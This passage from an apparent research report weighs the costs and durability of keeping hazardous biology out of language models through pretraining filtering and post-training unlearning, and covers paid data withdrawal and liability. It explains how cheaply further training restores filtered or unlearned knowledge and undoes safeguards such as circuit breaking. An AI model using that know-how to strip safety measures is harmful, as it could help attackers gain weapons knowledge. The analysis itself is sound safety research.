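Under data protection law, people can sometimes withdraw data after a company has trained on it. The company might then pay them to change their minds. Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, model this for a mobile phone network that trains a language model on its customers' records. Removing records makes the model less accurate and forces the company to retrain, so its cost is

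C(y) = αA(y) + βT(y)

Here y is the amount of data that stays, A is the loss of accuracy and T is the time spent retraining. The weights α and β convert A and T into money. Retraining time is proportional to the amount of data that stays, but is zero if nobody withdraws any data.

Each customer values withdrawing data at λ ln(x + 1), where x is the amount withdrawn and λ measures how much that person cares about privacy. The company doesn't know anyone's λ, so it offers a low price per record and raises it in rounds, and customers decide how many records to leave in at each price. Someone with nine records and a λ of 10 would leave in none at a price of 1, five at 2, eight at 5 and all nine at 10.

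In 5,000 simulated runs, this achieved at least 99% of the total benefit possible if the company had known everyone's preferences and set each person's price accordingly. A company that wants to pay for data may therefore not need to investigate how much each customer values privacy, which would itself be an intrusion.

The result depends on customers acting separately and on privacy having the assumed mathematical form. The jump in retraining time could also create a hold-up problem. If everyone else has agreed to stay, the last person to refuse forces the company to retrain on nearly all the data, and could demand a payment close to the full cost of retraining. Cheap unlearning would remove most of this bargaining power, as it did for the copyright owner in the first section.

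*Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies a system in which people keep their data on their own devices and send only model updates to a central server. The server first offers people payment to take part. After training, some people ask to leave, and the server selects which of them to pay to stay. Everyone who remains must then help remove the influence of those who left.

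A large payment for staying encourages people to threaten to leave just to collect it, but with a small one the server loses people who have rare and useful data. In simulations, planning both payments together cut the server's costs by up to 53.91% compared with existing methods. Ding and colleagues also find that users can end up better off when unlearning costs them more, because the server can't see their true costs and overpays to be sure of keeping them.

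Their mathematics assumes that training always leads to a single best set of weights, which isn't true of large language models. It also assumes that people can withdraw their data and have the server act on the withdrawal. Most authors have no such right over a finished model, and unless a court gives them that right, a developer has little reason to pay them to leave their work in.

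## Filtering hazardous biology out before training

Developers also leave out text that could teach a model something dangerous. A scientific paper on how a virus spreads between mammals may be free to copy, but a developer may not want its model to explain the methods to anyone who asks. As in the first section's rule, the costs are the work of filtering (F) and the value lost with the data (V).

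*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of this kind of filtering. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, some with hazardous biology in their training data and some without. Stella Biderman, a team member, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it takes so much time and money.

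### A keyword list, then a classifier

The team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons, rather than real weapons instructions. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge, so a low score suggests a model also lacks the dangerous knowledge. The set comes with 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

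The first stage of the filter is a keyword list. A language model picked technical terms out of the hazardous papers, and the team kept 6,178 that were much less common in general biology. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% contained too few to need further checking and went straight into training.

In the second stage, a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, estimates how likely each remaining document is to be hazardous. The team trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Some were papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge outside a scientific journal. The team rejected a document if any part of it had more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

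Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the text took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About 70% of that went on one-time preparation, such as generating labelled examples. But the filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 needed to train a model. The 0.83% counts arithmetic operations, so the chips were probably idle for much of the filtering run. At $2 per chip-hour, the filtering run cost about $5,800 and each training run about $31,000.

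### What the filtered models lost

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more questions and answers. The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed every document with two or more of the terms. The weak filter did the same for the web text but added the classifier in the final stage, which cleared about half of the documents the keywords had flagged. The team replaced the removed text so that every model trained on the same amount.

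| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | none | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Final-stage documents removed | none | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazard questions, choosing from four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard questions, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| School and professional exams (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

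Guessing would score 25% on the hazard questions. When the models could compare four answers, the weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. When they had to judge each answer separately, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. One likely reason for the difference is that the answer choices contain clues. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set of 1,273 questions. The team had already dropped 405 of these because three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question, but some clues probably remained.

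The weak filter's higher average on the general tests comes almost entirely from one test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing virology papers is unlikely to improve that score, so it is safer to conclude that the filter did no measurable harm. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

All these models were weak by current standards. The smaller Apertus model, for example, scored 62.9% on MMLU. Filtering makes little difference to a model that would have learned little virology anyway, so the results may understate its effect on a better model.

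### Training the knowledge back in

Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't stop anyone from training a downloaded copy further. The team tested this by training its filtered models on papers of the kind it had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Further training quickly undid it, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Companies often adapt open-weight models to their own documents, so they could remove circuit breaking by accident.

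Still, 300 million tokens is only 0.05% of what the models first trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse the filter costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding suitable text to be harder, because creating the WMDP papers and questions, which also cover other fields, cost more than $200,000. The protection this difficulty provides depends on how much of the relevant material is already public.

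A filtered model can also use hazardous text that somebody gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions and gave the filtered models a paper's abstract containing the answer to each one, and the models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using supplied text this way, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied text. Someone who already has the right paper needs the model less, though a capable model could still help them understand it.

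The team also tried training models on false versions of the hazardous papers. This added little protection and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned which answers sound plausible even from false biology.

### Anthropic's filter, and filtering word by word

In the same month, Anthropic tested a broader filter aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding harmful documents, ranging from a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude did best on test documents, but using it to read the whole training collection would have cost too much. A much smaller model trained for the job did almost as well, scoring 0.94 out of 1 against Claude's 0.96.

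The researchers then trained pairs of models with and without the documents that the small classifier flagged. Filtering lowered the score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the other tests. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. The drop was under three points because that margin was small to begin with.

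Using Claude to double-check the small classifier's choices made the filter useless, and the harmful score rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents, which a language model wrote, were too unlike real web pages. A classifier's test score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will filter. The developer may have to train a model to find out, which costs far more than the classifier.

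Filtering whole documents also wastes text. An article about hydroponic farming might mention *E. coli* once, and a document filter must keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and tried to keep a model from learning it while preserving the model's knowledge of biology. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

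A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute. A model trained with whole documents filtered out did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 as much. Both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but not in other subjects.

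A model without medical knowledge may still answer medical questions. When asked how adults get botulism, one filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Developers can train such a model to refuse instead. After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one.

### Would it work on a leading model?

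Nobody has published a test of filtering on a model the size of the leading chatbots. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models, with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Encouragingly, filtering set the larger models back further on the removed subjects, while their other abilities stayed close to normal. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern in medicine.

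The pattern might not continue, because a very capable model could learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses, or work out missing facts from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

Researchers also disagree about how well a filter's protection lasts. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. At 3 billion weights, filtering made the model clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. Further training restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The data was public, so there was no $200,000 obstacle. Larger models cost more to restore and needed more further training as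 a share of the original run, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their language models grew.

*DETER* (2026) reports a much weaker result for medical filtering in a model with about a billion weights. After further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, the filtered model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. Adding training steps that suppressed medical knowledge raised the amount needed to about 2 million tokens, which is still very little.

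These figures are hard to compare with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* counted correct answers to specialist questions, while *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical text. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns many of the facts in them. The subjects, sizes and filters also differed. The 300 million figure comes from one set of models and one test, so a developer shouldn't expect the same from every filter.

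### What a filter costs

The table applies O'Brien and colleagues' costs to a training run the size of Grok 4's. It assumes 15 trillion tokens of text, a price of $2 per chip-hour and filtering costs that rise in proportion to the amount of text.

| | 6.9-billion-weight model | Run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $31,000 | $490 million |
| Running the filter | $5,800 | $157,000 |
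| Expert papers and questions | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Filtering and expert labelling together cost a large developer less than 0.1% of the cost of the training run, but the labels could cost a small team more than six times as much as the model. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this expense by using the public WMDP collection. A developer that also wants to exclude chemical or nuclear knowledge needs more labels, but even ten sets at $200,000 each would cost only $2 million.

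Most of what the keyword list removed was probably harmless. On labelled test documents, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share must be lower on the open web, where hazardous papers are rarer. Another version of the filter removed web documents only if the classifier rated them more likely hazardous than not. It removed 0.94% of web documents, while the keyword list removed 8.42%. If the classifier was right, about 89% of the web documents that the keyword list removed were harmless.

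The cautious classifier made mistakes too. It removed an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid, a report on oil prices and a discussion of how to protect computer code. Losing such pages matters little when the developer has plenty of similar text.

Useful biology is harder to replace. Many of the discarded documents were ordinary medical research, such as a study of liver disease in patients with hepatitis B. Losing them would hardly change scores on general tests, but a vaccine researcher might notice. In the opt-out experiments by Fan and colleagues, medical pages were among the few kinds of material whose removal made a consistent difference.

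A developer could train a second model for trusted researchers, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost prohibitive for a leading model. Five versions at $490 million each would cost $2.45 billion. Roland and colleagues propose a cheaper method that confines each hazardous subject to a removable part of a single model. In their tests, it worked about as well as separate filtering and cut the training cost for five versions by a factor of five. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model.

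### A mistake found after training

Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can make up for some of these errors, but it also discards more useful text. In their experiments, a filter that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than one used from the start.

If a developer finishes a $490 million training run and then discovers that its filter missed an important set of papers, it has to choose between retraining the model and unlearning the material. Neither option fixes copies that people have already downloaded.

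If a filter removes too much, the developer can restore the useful text with further training, which Rathi and Radford expect to be fairly efficient. Developers therefore have good reason to err on the side of strict filtering. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a stricter filter cuts the chance of missing something serious from 5% to 1%. If the developer would retrain the model after such a miss, the stricter filter saves $19.6 million on average. It is worth using unless the extra text it discards is worth more.

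However, the easier it is for a developer to restore removed knowledge, the easier it is for somebody else to do so with an open-weight copy. A company that keeps its weights private can restore the knowledge easily without this risk, as long as nobody steals the weights.

### Why hazardous biology costs less to exclude than copyrighted text

A safety filter can classify a document by its words, because several virology terms together are good evidence of its subject. The wording of a short story doesn't show whether its author agreed to its use in AI training. To check that, a developer needs outside records such as robots.txt files or licences, which are often missing or wrong.

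Hazardous biology is also a small part of what people write, and a model can do most other tasks without it. On two tests of everyday knowledge, the strong safety filter lowered the score for physical tasks by 0.7 points and barely changed the score for finishing descriptions of events. In the Common Pile experiment, training only on openly licensed text lowered these scores by 7.6 and 8.3 points. The models differed in size, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

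Honouring website opt-outs is more comparable to safety filtering. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, it removed about 8% of the text, a share similar to the strong safety filter's, and had little effect on general scores. Safety filtering therefore sacrifices much less than using only openly licensed text, but not clearly less than honouring the opt-outs that website owners had made by early 2025.

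In one respect, hazardous material is harder to filter than copyrighted material. Copyright protects a novelist's expression, not the bare facts about the book, so a developer that excludes a novel can usually keep a review that summarises the plot. But a clear summary of a dangerous experiment may be as useful to an attacker as the original paper, so a safety filter has to catch the same knowledge in lectures, exam questions and other languages. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier was trained only on English.

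Excluding other hazardous material may cost more than excluding biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist further training better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for general behaviour such as being abusive. In computer security, the difficulty is that the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a system also helps a programmer protect it. A company selling a coding assistant could lose much of the product's value by removing that knowledge, so V might be the filter's largest cost instead of close to zero.

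## Removing hazardous knowledge after training

A developer that finds hazardous knowledge in a finished model can try to make the model unlearn it for a few thousand dollars of computing. The model may then fail every test of that knowledge but regain it after a little more training. Lasting removal costs far more, unless the developer prepared for it before training the model.

### Two ways to unlearn

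Approximate unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as virology papers, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the model gives the correct next token in a virology paper a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 10% the loss is 2.3, and at 0.1% it is 6.9. The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point, and a developer that continues for too long can damage the model's performance on every subject.

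Developers usually add the retain set to limit this damage. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, write the combined goal like this:

Total loss = −(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

The software lowers this total, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. A variant called negative preference optimisation makes smaller changes to the model once it has become worse at the forget set, which delays the collapse. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, still call gradient ascent notoriously unstable at scale.

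Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal processing instead. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next a long list of numbers called activations. RMU changes some of the weights so that hazardous text produces the wrong activations partway through, which leaves the later layers little to work with. An early version appeared in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the hazard questions O'Brien and colleagues used. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original:

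Forget loss = average of ‖A_new − (A_old + c·h)‖² over hazardous text

Retain loss = average of ‖A_new − A_old‖² over harmless text

Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

A_new and A_old are the activations of the changed model and the frozen copy at one layer, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The direction h and the multiplier c set the target for the hazardous activations, and α sets how much the harmless text counts. In the early version, h was the difference between the activations for two prompts, one describing the model as a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism and the other as an expert. According to Ren and colleagues, methods of this kind now steer activations towards random directions or a refusal.

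RMU takes little compute because it computes the loss at one layer and changes weights in only three. The WMDP team used Wikipedia articles as the retain set because using papers closer to the hazardous subjects tended to restore the knowledge. The team did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because it doubted the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations indiscriminately, even though different kinds of knowledge overlap inside a model.

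### What the 100,000-fold saving leaves out

In *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024) made an early estimate of how much computation unlearning saves. They calculated that retraining Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, on its 3 trillion tokens would take 1.08 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Unlearning by gradient ascent on 2,000 passages of 4,096 tokens took 2.95 × 10¹⁷, about 366,000 times fewer. Adding a retain set doubled the number of operations, to about 183,000 times fewer than retraining.

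These ratios mostly reflect how little text the researchers removed. The 8.2 million tokens they removed were one part in 366,000 of the training data. Unlearning a tenth of the data by gradient ascent would still have taken a tenth as much compute as retraining.

If one attempt at removal costs 1/100,000 as much as training, an attempt on a model that cost $490 million to train would cost $4,900 in computing. But the developer also has to find the material. Yao and colleagues asked several companies for samples of their training data, and only Yi's developers replied. A company can search its own data, but the expert work behind the WMDP questions and papers cost about 40 times as much as that attempt.

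Testing is also difficult. The researchers couldn't afford to retrain Yi-6B for comparison, so they estimated a retrained model's performance from how well the original predicted similar documents it hadn't been trained on. Yi-6B predicted its training books clearly better than new books, and the researchers tuned the unlearning to close that gap. There was hardly any gap for scientific papers. Before any unlearning, a test for whether a paper had been in the training data scored 50.8, where guessing scores 50.

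Unlearning can also cause unintended damage to a model's skills. When the researchers removed 2,000 files of computer code, one combination of gradient ascent and a retain set cut the model's score on a programming test from 16.5% to 2.4%. Its MMLU score fell by only about one point, so a developer that checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. Gradient ascent alone lowered the programming score by less than two points.

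Suppose a developer makes 50 attempts at $4,900 each, pays $200,000 for expert labels and spends $500,000 on testing, a figure invented for this example. The total is $945,000, still only about 0.2% of the cost of retraining. This total leaves out residual exposure, the cost that could change the developer's decision. Residual exposure depends on whether the removed knowledge stays removed.

### How removed knowledge comes back

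*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of tamper resistance on a small model trained on Wikipedia. After treatment with RMU, an unlearning method, the model needed further training on about 13 million tokens of biology to return to the level of an untreated one. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million tokens to reach that level.

Tests of other methods gave similar results. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models treated with standard methods, including gradient ascent, rapidly recovered a set of invented facts. Its own method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on the paper's smallest removal task, against 0.64 for negative preference optimisation, but its performance deteriorated after one pass of further training on the removed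 material. A good score just after unlearning is therefore a poor guide to how long the removal will last.

In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), further teaching restored much but not all of the removed knowledge, and the shortfall was larger when the researchers had removed more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which unlearned models revealed removed information without further training when researchers reworded or translated their questions.

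*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why removed knowledge can return. Most methods change the dominant patterns in a model's activations, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to weaker patterns last longer, and with a method that targets them, less of the hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security came back after further training.

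Newer methods also do less damage. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower hazard scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on models with up to 34 billion weights. But these scores are from models that had not been trained further after the removal.

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) suggests that changing a model's outputs isn't enough to remove its knowledge. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When both models were then taught Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only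 model did. The bilingual model's weights had evidently kept something useful for learning Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

### Unlearning, then training a fresh model

Lee and colleagues turned this finding into a method. The developer first unlearns the hazardous knowledge in the usual way, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to match the unlearned model's predictions on ordinary training text. This is distillation from a model that behaves as if it lacked the knowledge. In tests that removed Korean, or multiplication and division, the new models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned ones, and some came close to models trained on filtered data. The result depends on how well the unlearning works. In the arithmetic test, RMU damaged the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, and the model distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

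Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried resetting the old one only partly:

New weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

If α is 0, the weights don't change, and if α and β are both 1, random numbers replace them entirely. For example, if a weight is 0.50, the random number is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Doing this to every weight damages the whole model, and distillation from the unlearned version then repairs it. A larger α makes the removal more durable, but the repair takes more compute.

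At its strongest setting, this method was as durable as retraining with perfect filtering and used 60–80% as much compute. For a $490 million model, that would cost $294 million to $392 million. The saving is useful only to a developer that has already trained the model. Filtering beforehand would have added about $357,000, for the filter and the expert labels, to the cost of a training run the developer needed anyway.

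The method also required labels for only 0.01% of the training text. Lee and colleagues consider this a major advantage over filtering, which needs a decision about every document. But O'Brien and colleagues used software to make those decisions, so filtering doesn't need experts to read everything either.

Researchers disagree about whether the method saves anything. Critics say that RMU in effect detects hazardous text and responds with noise, so training a new model on its predictions amounts to filtering with extra steps. A developer could instead label a small sample, train a classifier on it and skip whatever the classifier flags. Defenders reply that the developer can test and correct the unlearned model before the expensive step, but can see a filter's effect only after a training run. The critics doubt that such tests reveal much, because ordinary unlearning is shallow.

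Defenders also point out that filtering may not be enough if the new model learns from an untreated model's predictions. Suppose a developer wants to remove the fact that a company has a laboratory in Leeds. The developer filters out every sentence about Leeds but keeps a harmless one about the company's laboratory in Lyon. When the untreated model predicts the city in that sentence, it gives some probability to Leeds, and the new model learns to do the same. Training directly on the filtered text avoids this problem, but that is just retraining.

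The partial reset also took more compute than the critics had hoped. Getting halfway from the durability of ordinary unlearning to that of filtering took around 30% of the compute for retraining, not the 1% or so they had hoped for. Large developers may know faster ways to distil a model. They could also try a weak reset, which takes little compute, before running a full one.

Unlearning before distillation makes most sense for a company that already plans to distil its model, for example to sell a smaller and cheaper version. The unlearning step adds little to the cost and could make the removal durable in the small model, although the large model still contains the knowledge.

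The evidence from more realistic models is weaker. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, a mild reset made hazardous biology and computer security harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used 0.015% as much text as the original training.

### Splitting the data before training

SISA, the scheme that trains separate models on separate parts of the data, requires preparation but makes later removal cheaper. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, worked out how much retraining a developer should expect if it handles K removal requests together and they fall at random among S equal parts:

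Expected share of a full retraining ≈ 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

The chance that one request misses a particular part is 1 − 1/S, so the chance that all K requests miss it is (1 − 1/S)^K. The table applies the formula to a $200 million model with 20 parts.

| Removal requests | Expected share retrained | Cost in one batch | Cost if handled one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $10 million | $10 million |
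| 10 | 40% | $80 million | $100 million |
| 20 | 64% | $128 million | $200 million |
| 60 | 95% | $191 million | $600 million |

Saving copies of each model during training reduces the cost further, because the developer can restart from the last copy made before the model trained on the document. With many saved copies, a single removal request costs $6.7 million on average, about a third less.

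SISA produces a weaker model and requires more storage. In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the model's five best guesses included the correct category 19 percentage points less often, and handling 39 removal requests was only 1.36 times faster than full retraining. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the accuracy loss on a similar task to about two points, but removing anything from that starting model then takes a lot of computation. Lizzo and Heck conclude that SISA is rarely practical for modern language models.

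SISA's guarantee is as strong as retraining's, but hazardous knowledge is seldom confined to one document. If a developer spread the 24,453 hazardous papers in the WMDP collection randomly across 20 parts, each part would hold about 1,200 and the developer would have to retrain everything. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that people are likely to withdraw. A developer could put all its virology in one part and drop that part later, but it would first have to find the virology, which is most of the work of filtering.

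### Modules that a developer can switch off

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) also keeps data sets apart but combines the results into a single model. It starts with a model with 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each contributor freezes a copy of this model and trains an extra module, called an expert, to work alongside it. The contributor then hands over the expert and keeps the data. Because every expert learned to work with the same frozen model, the developer can combine them without training them together. A small component called a router chooses which experts process each token.

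To withdraw a contributor's data, the developer deletes the expert trained on it and the matching router entry, which requires no further training. The researchers simulated seven contributors, with collections such as news, Reddit posts and academic papers. Adding all seven experts raised the public model's average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

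Keeping the data apart lowers quality somewhat. In a smaller test, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 with about twice the compute. With the same compute as FlexOlmo, the joint model could train on only half the data and averaged 46.3. FlexOlmo is also expensive to run. A version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights, and that extra computation continues for as long as people use it.

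The guarantee covers only the contributor's own collection, so deleting the expert doesn't remove articles that also appear in the public text. An optional last step adjusts the router on public text chosen for its resemblance to the contributors' data, so a contributor who wants a strict guarantee should ask the developer to skip that step or repeat it after the withdrawal. While the expert is in place, some of its training data may be recoverable. The researchers extracted 0.7% of a sample of mathematics documents from FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never trained on that collection.

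A developer could use the same design for hazardous biology by putting virology in one expert and giving only approved researchers access to it. But the developer would still have to keep virology out of the public text, and every version of the model would learn from any virology paper left in that text.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing tolerates missed papers better. The developer reserves a small group of weights for an unwanted subject and steers what the model learns about that subject into them. Shilov and colleagues tested a form called selective gradient masking, which treats the training text in three ways:

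- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Some of the harmless text passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it as from any other text. With gradient masking, the model already relies on the reserved weights for much of its virology, so most of what it learns from the missed paper should end up there too. The researchers tested this with stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had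 seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage into the other weights shrank as the models grew, but the largest model had only 64 million weights.

On Wikipedia, the method removed biology more thoroughly than filtering did at the same level of general ability. The treated model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. It took 5–6% more compute to reach a given level of general ability.

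At 5% of the training cost, gradient masking would add $24.5 million to a $490 million model, almost 70 times the cost of filtering and expert labels. If the developer would otherwise retrain after finding a gap in its filter, masking pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of retraining by at least five percentage points. But it also produces two models from one training run. The version that keeps its reserved weights still has the hazardous knowledge and could serve approved researchers. The removable subjects that Roland and colleagues tested offer the same advantage.

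These results come from very small models. Shilov and colleagues considered theirs too small to test meaningfully on the WMDP questions, so they measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia articles instead. They also expect that a model treated this way could still use hazardous text that someone gives it, as a filtered model could.

### Cost against durability

The table compares these methods for a model that cost $490 million to train. Most of the evidence comes from much smaller models, so the figures are only rough guides.

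| Method | Extra cost before removal | Cost of removal | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent or RMU | none | about $5,000 per attempt, plus labels and tests | low |
| Unlearning and a partial reset | none | $294–392 million at the strongest setting | up to that of filtering |
| Unlearning and a fresh model | none | close to a full training run | often close to that of filtering |
| SISA with 20 parts | weaker model, more storage | $24.5 million for one document | same as retraining |
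| FlexOlmo | some loss of quality, more computation per token | almost none | same as never using the contributor's data |
| Selective gradient masking | $24.5–29.4 million | almost none | similar to strict filtering |
| Retraining on filtered data | none | about $490 million | high |

How durable removal must be depends on who can train the model further. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough for harmful knowledge, while data protection law may require actual removal. Suppressing harmful knowledge seems reasonable for a model that only its developer can train further, but not for an open-weight one.

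### What an outsider can check

A buyer who can only ask a model questions can detect remaining hazardous knowledge but cannot confirm that all of it has been removed. In the Korean experiment, two models gave almost identical outputs, but one relearned the language much faster.

An auditor with access to the weights can train a copy further under secure conditions and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. Ideally, the auditor would compare this with how quickly a model that never had the knowledge learns it, but for a large model, that comparison model may not exist. The result covers only the kinds of training the auditor tried, and someone with more skill or money might recover more.

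If a court asked whether a particular document was ever in the training data, tests on the finished model might not be enough to tell. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the test did little better than guessing, even though the scientific papers had certainly been in the training data. Training records are better evidence, and with SISA an expert could also repeat the retraining of the part of the model that had been trained on the document. The new weights probably wouldn't match exactly, because training is partly random, but the two models should perform about equally well.

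FlexOlmo is easier to inspect than gradient masking. Deleting an expert leaves the other experts unchanged, so an auditor can confirm that the deleted expert is missing and compare the remaining weights with an earlier copy. The auditor still needs records showing that the contributor's data went only into that expert. With gradient masking, an auditor can see that the reserved weights are zero but would have to train a copy further to find out whether the knowledge had leaked into the other weights.

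A model may still be unsafe even when there is good evidence that a document has been removed. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can remove a specific paper on designing viruses from the training data, but can't remove a general idea, such as how to make a toxic molecule, in the same way, because the model may have pieced it together from many sources. A buyer worried about weapons would still have to test what the model can do.

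## Who pays when hazardous knowledge is left in a model

A buyer can test an AI model for dangerous knowledge before signing a contract, but the people an attacker might harm with that model have no contract, and nobody knows in advance who they are. Unlike a copyright owner such as GEMA, which can identify its songs, sue and quote a price, a future victim of a biological weapon holds no rights in virology papers and can't sell the developer permission to take the risk. After an attack, survivors would have to prove that a model had helped the attacker, and the developer might not have enough money to pay them.

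### The developer's share of the harm

The first section's rule leaves out harm the developer doesn't pay for. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with hazardous knowledge has a 5% chance of contributing to an attack that does $1 billion of harm. The developer would bear 2% of that harm through damages and lost business, and would then spend $2 million on unlearning.

Cost of waiting to the developer = 0.05 × (0.02 × 1,000 + 2) = 1.1

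Cost of waiting to society = 0.05 × (1,000 + 2) = 50.1

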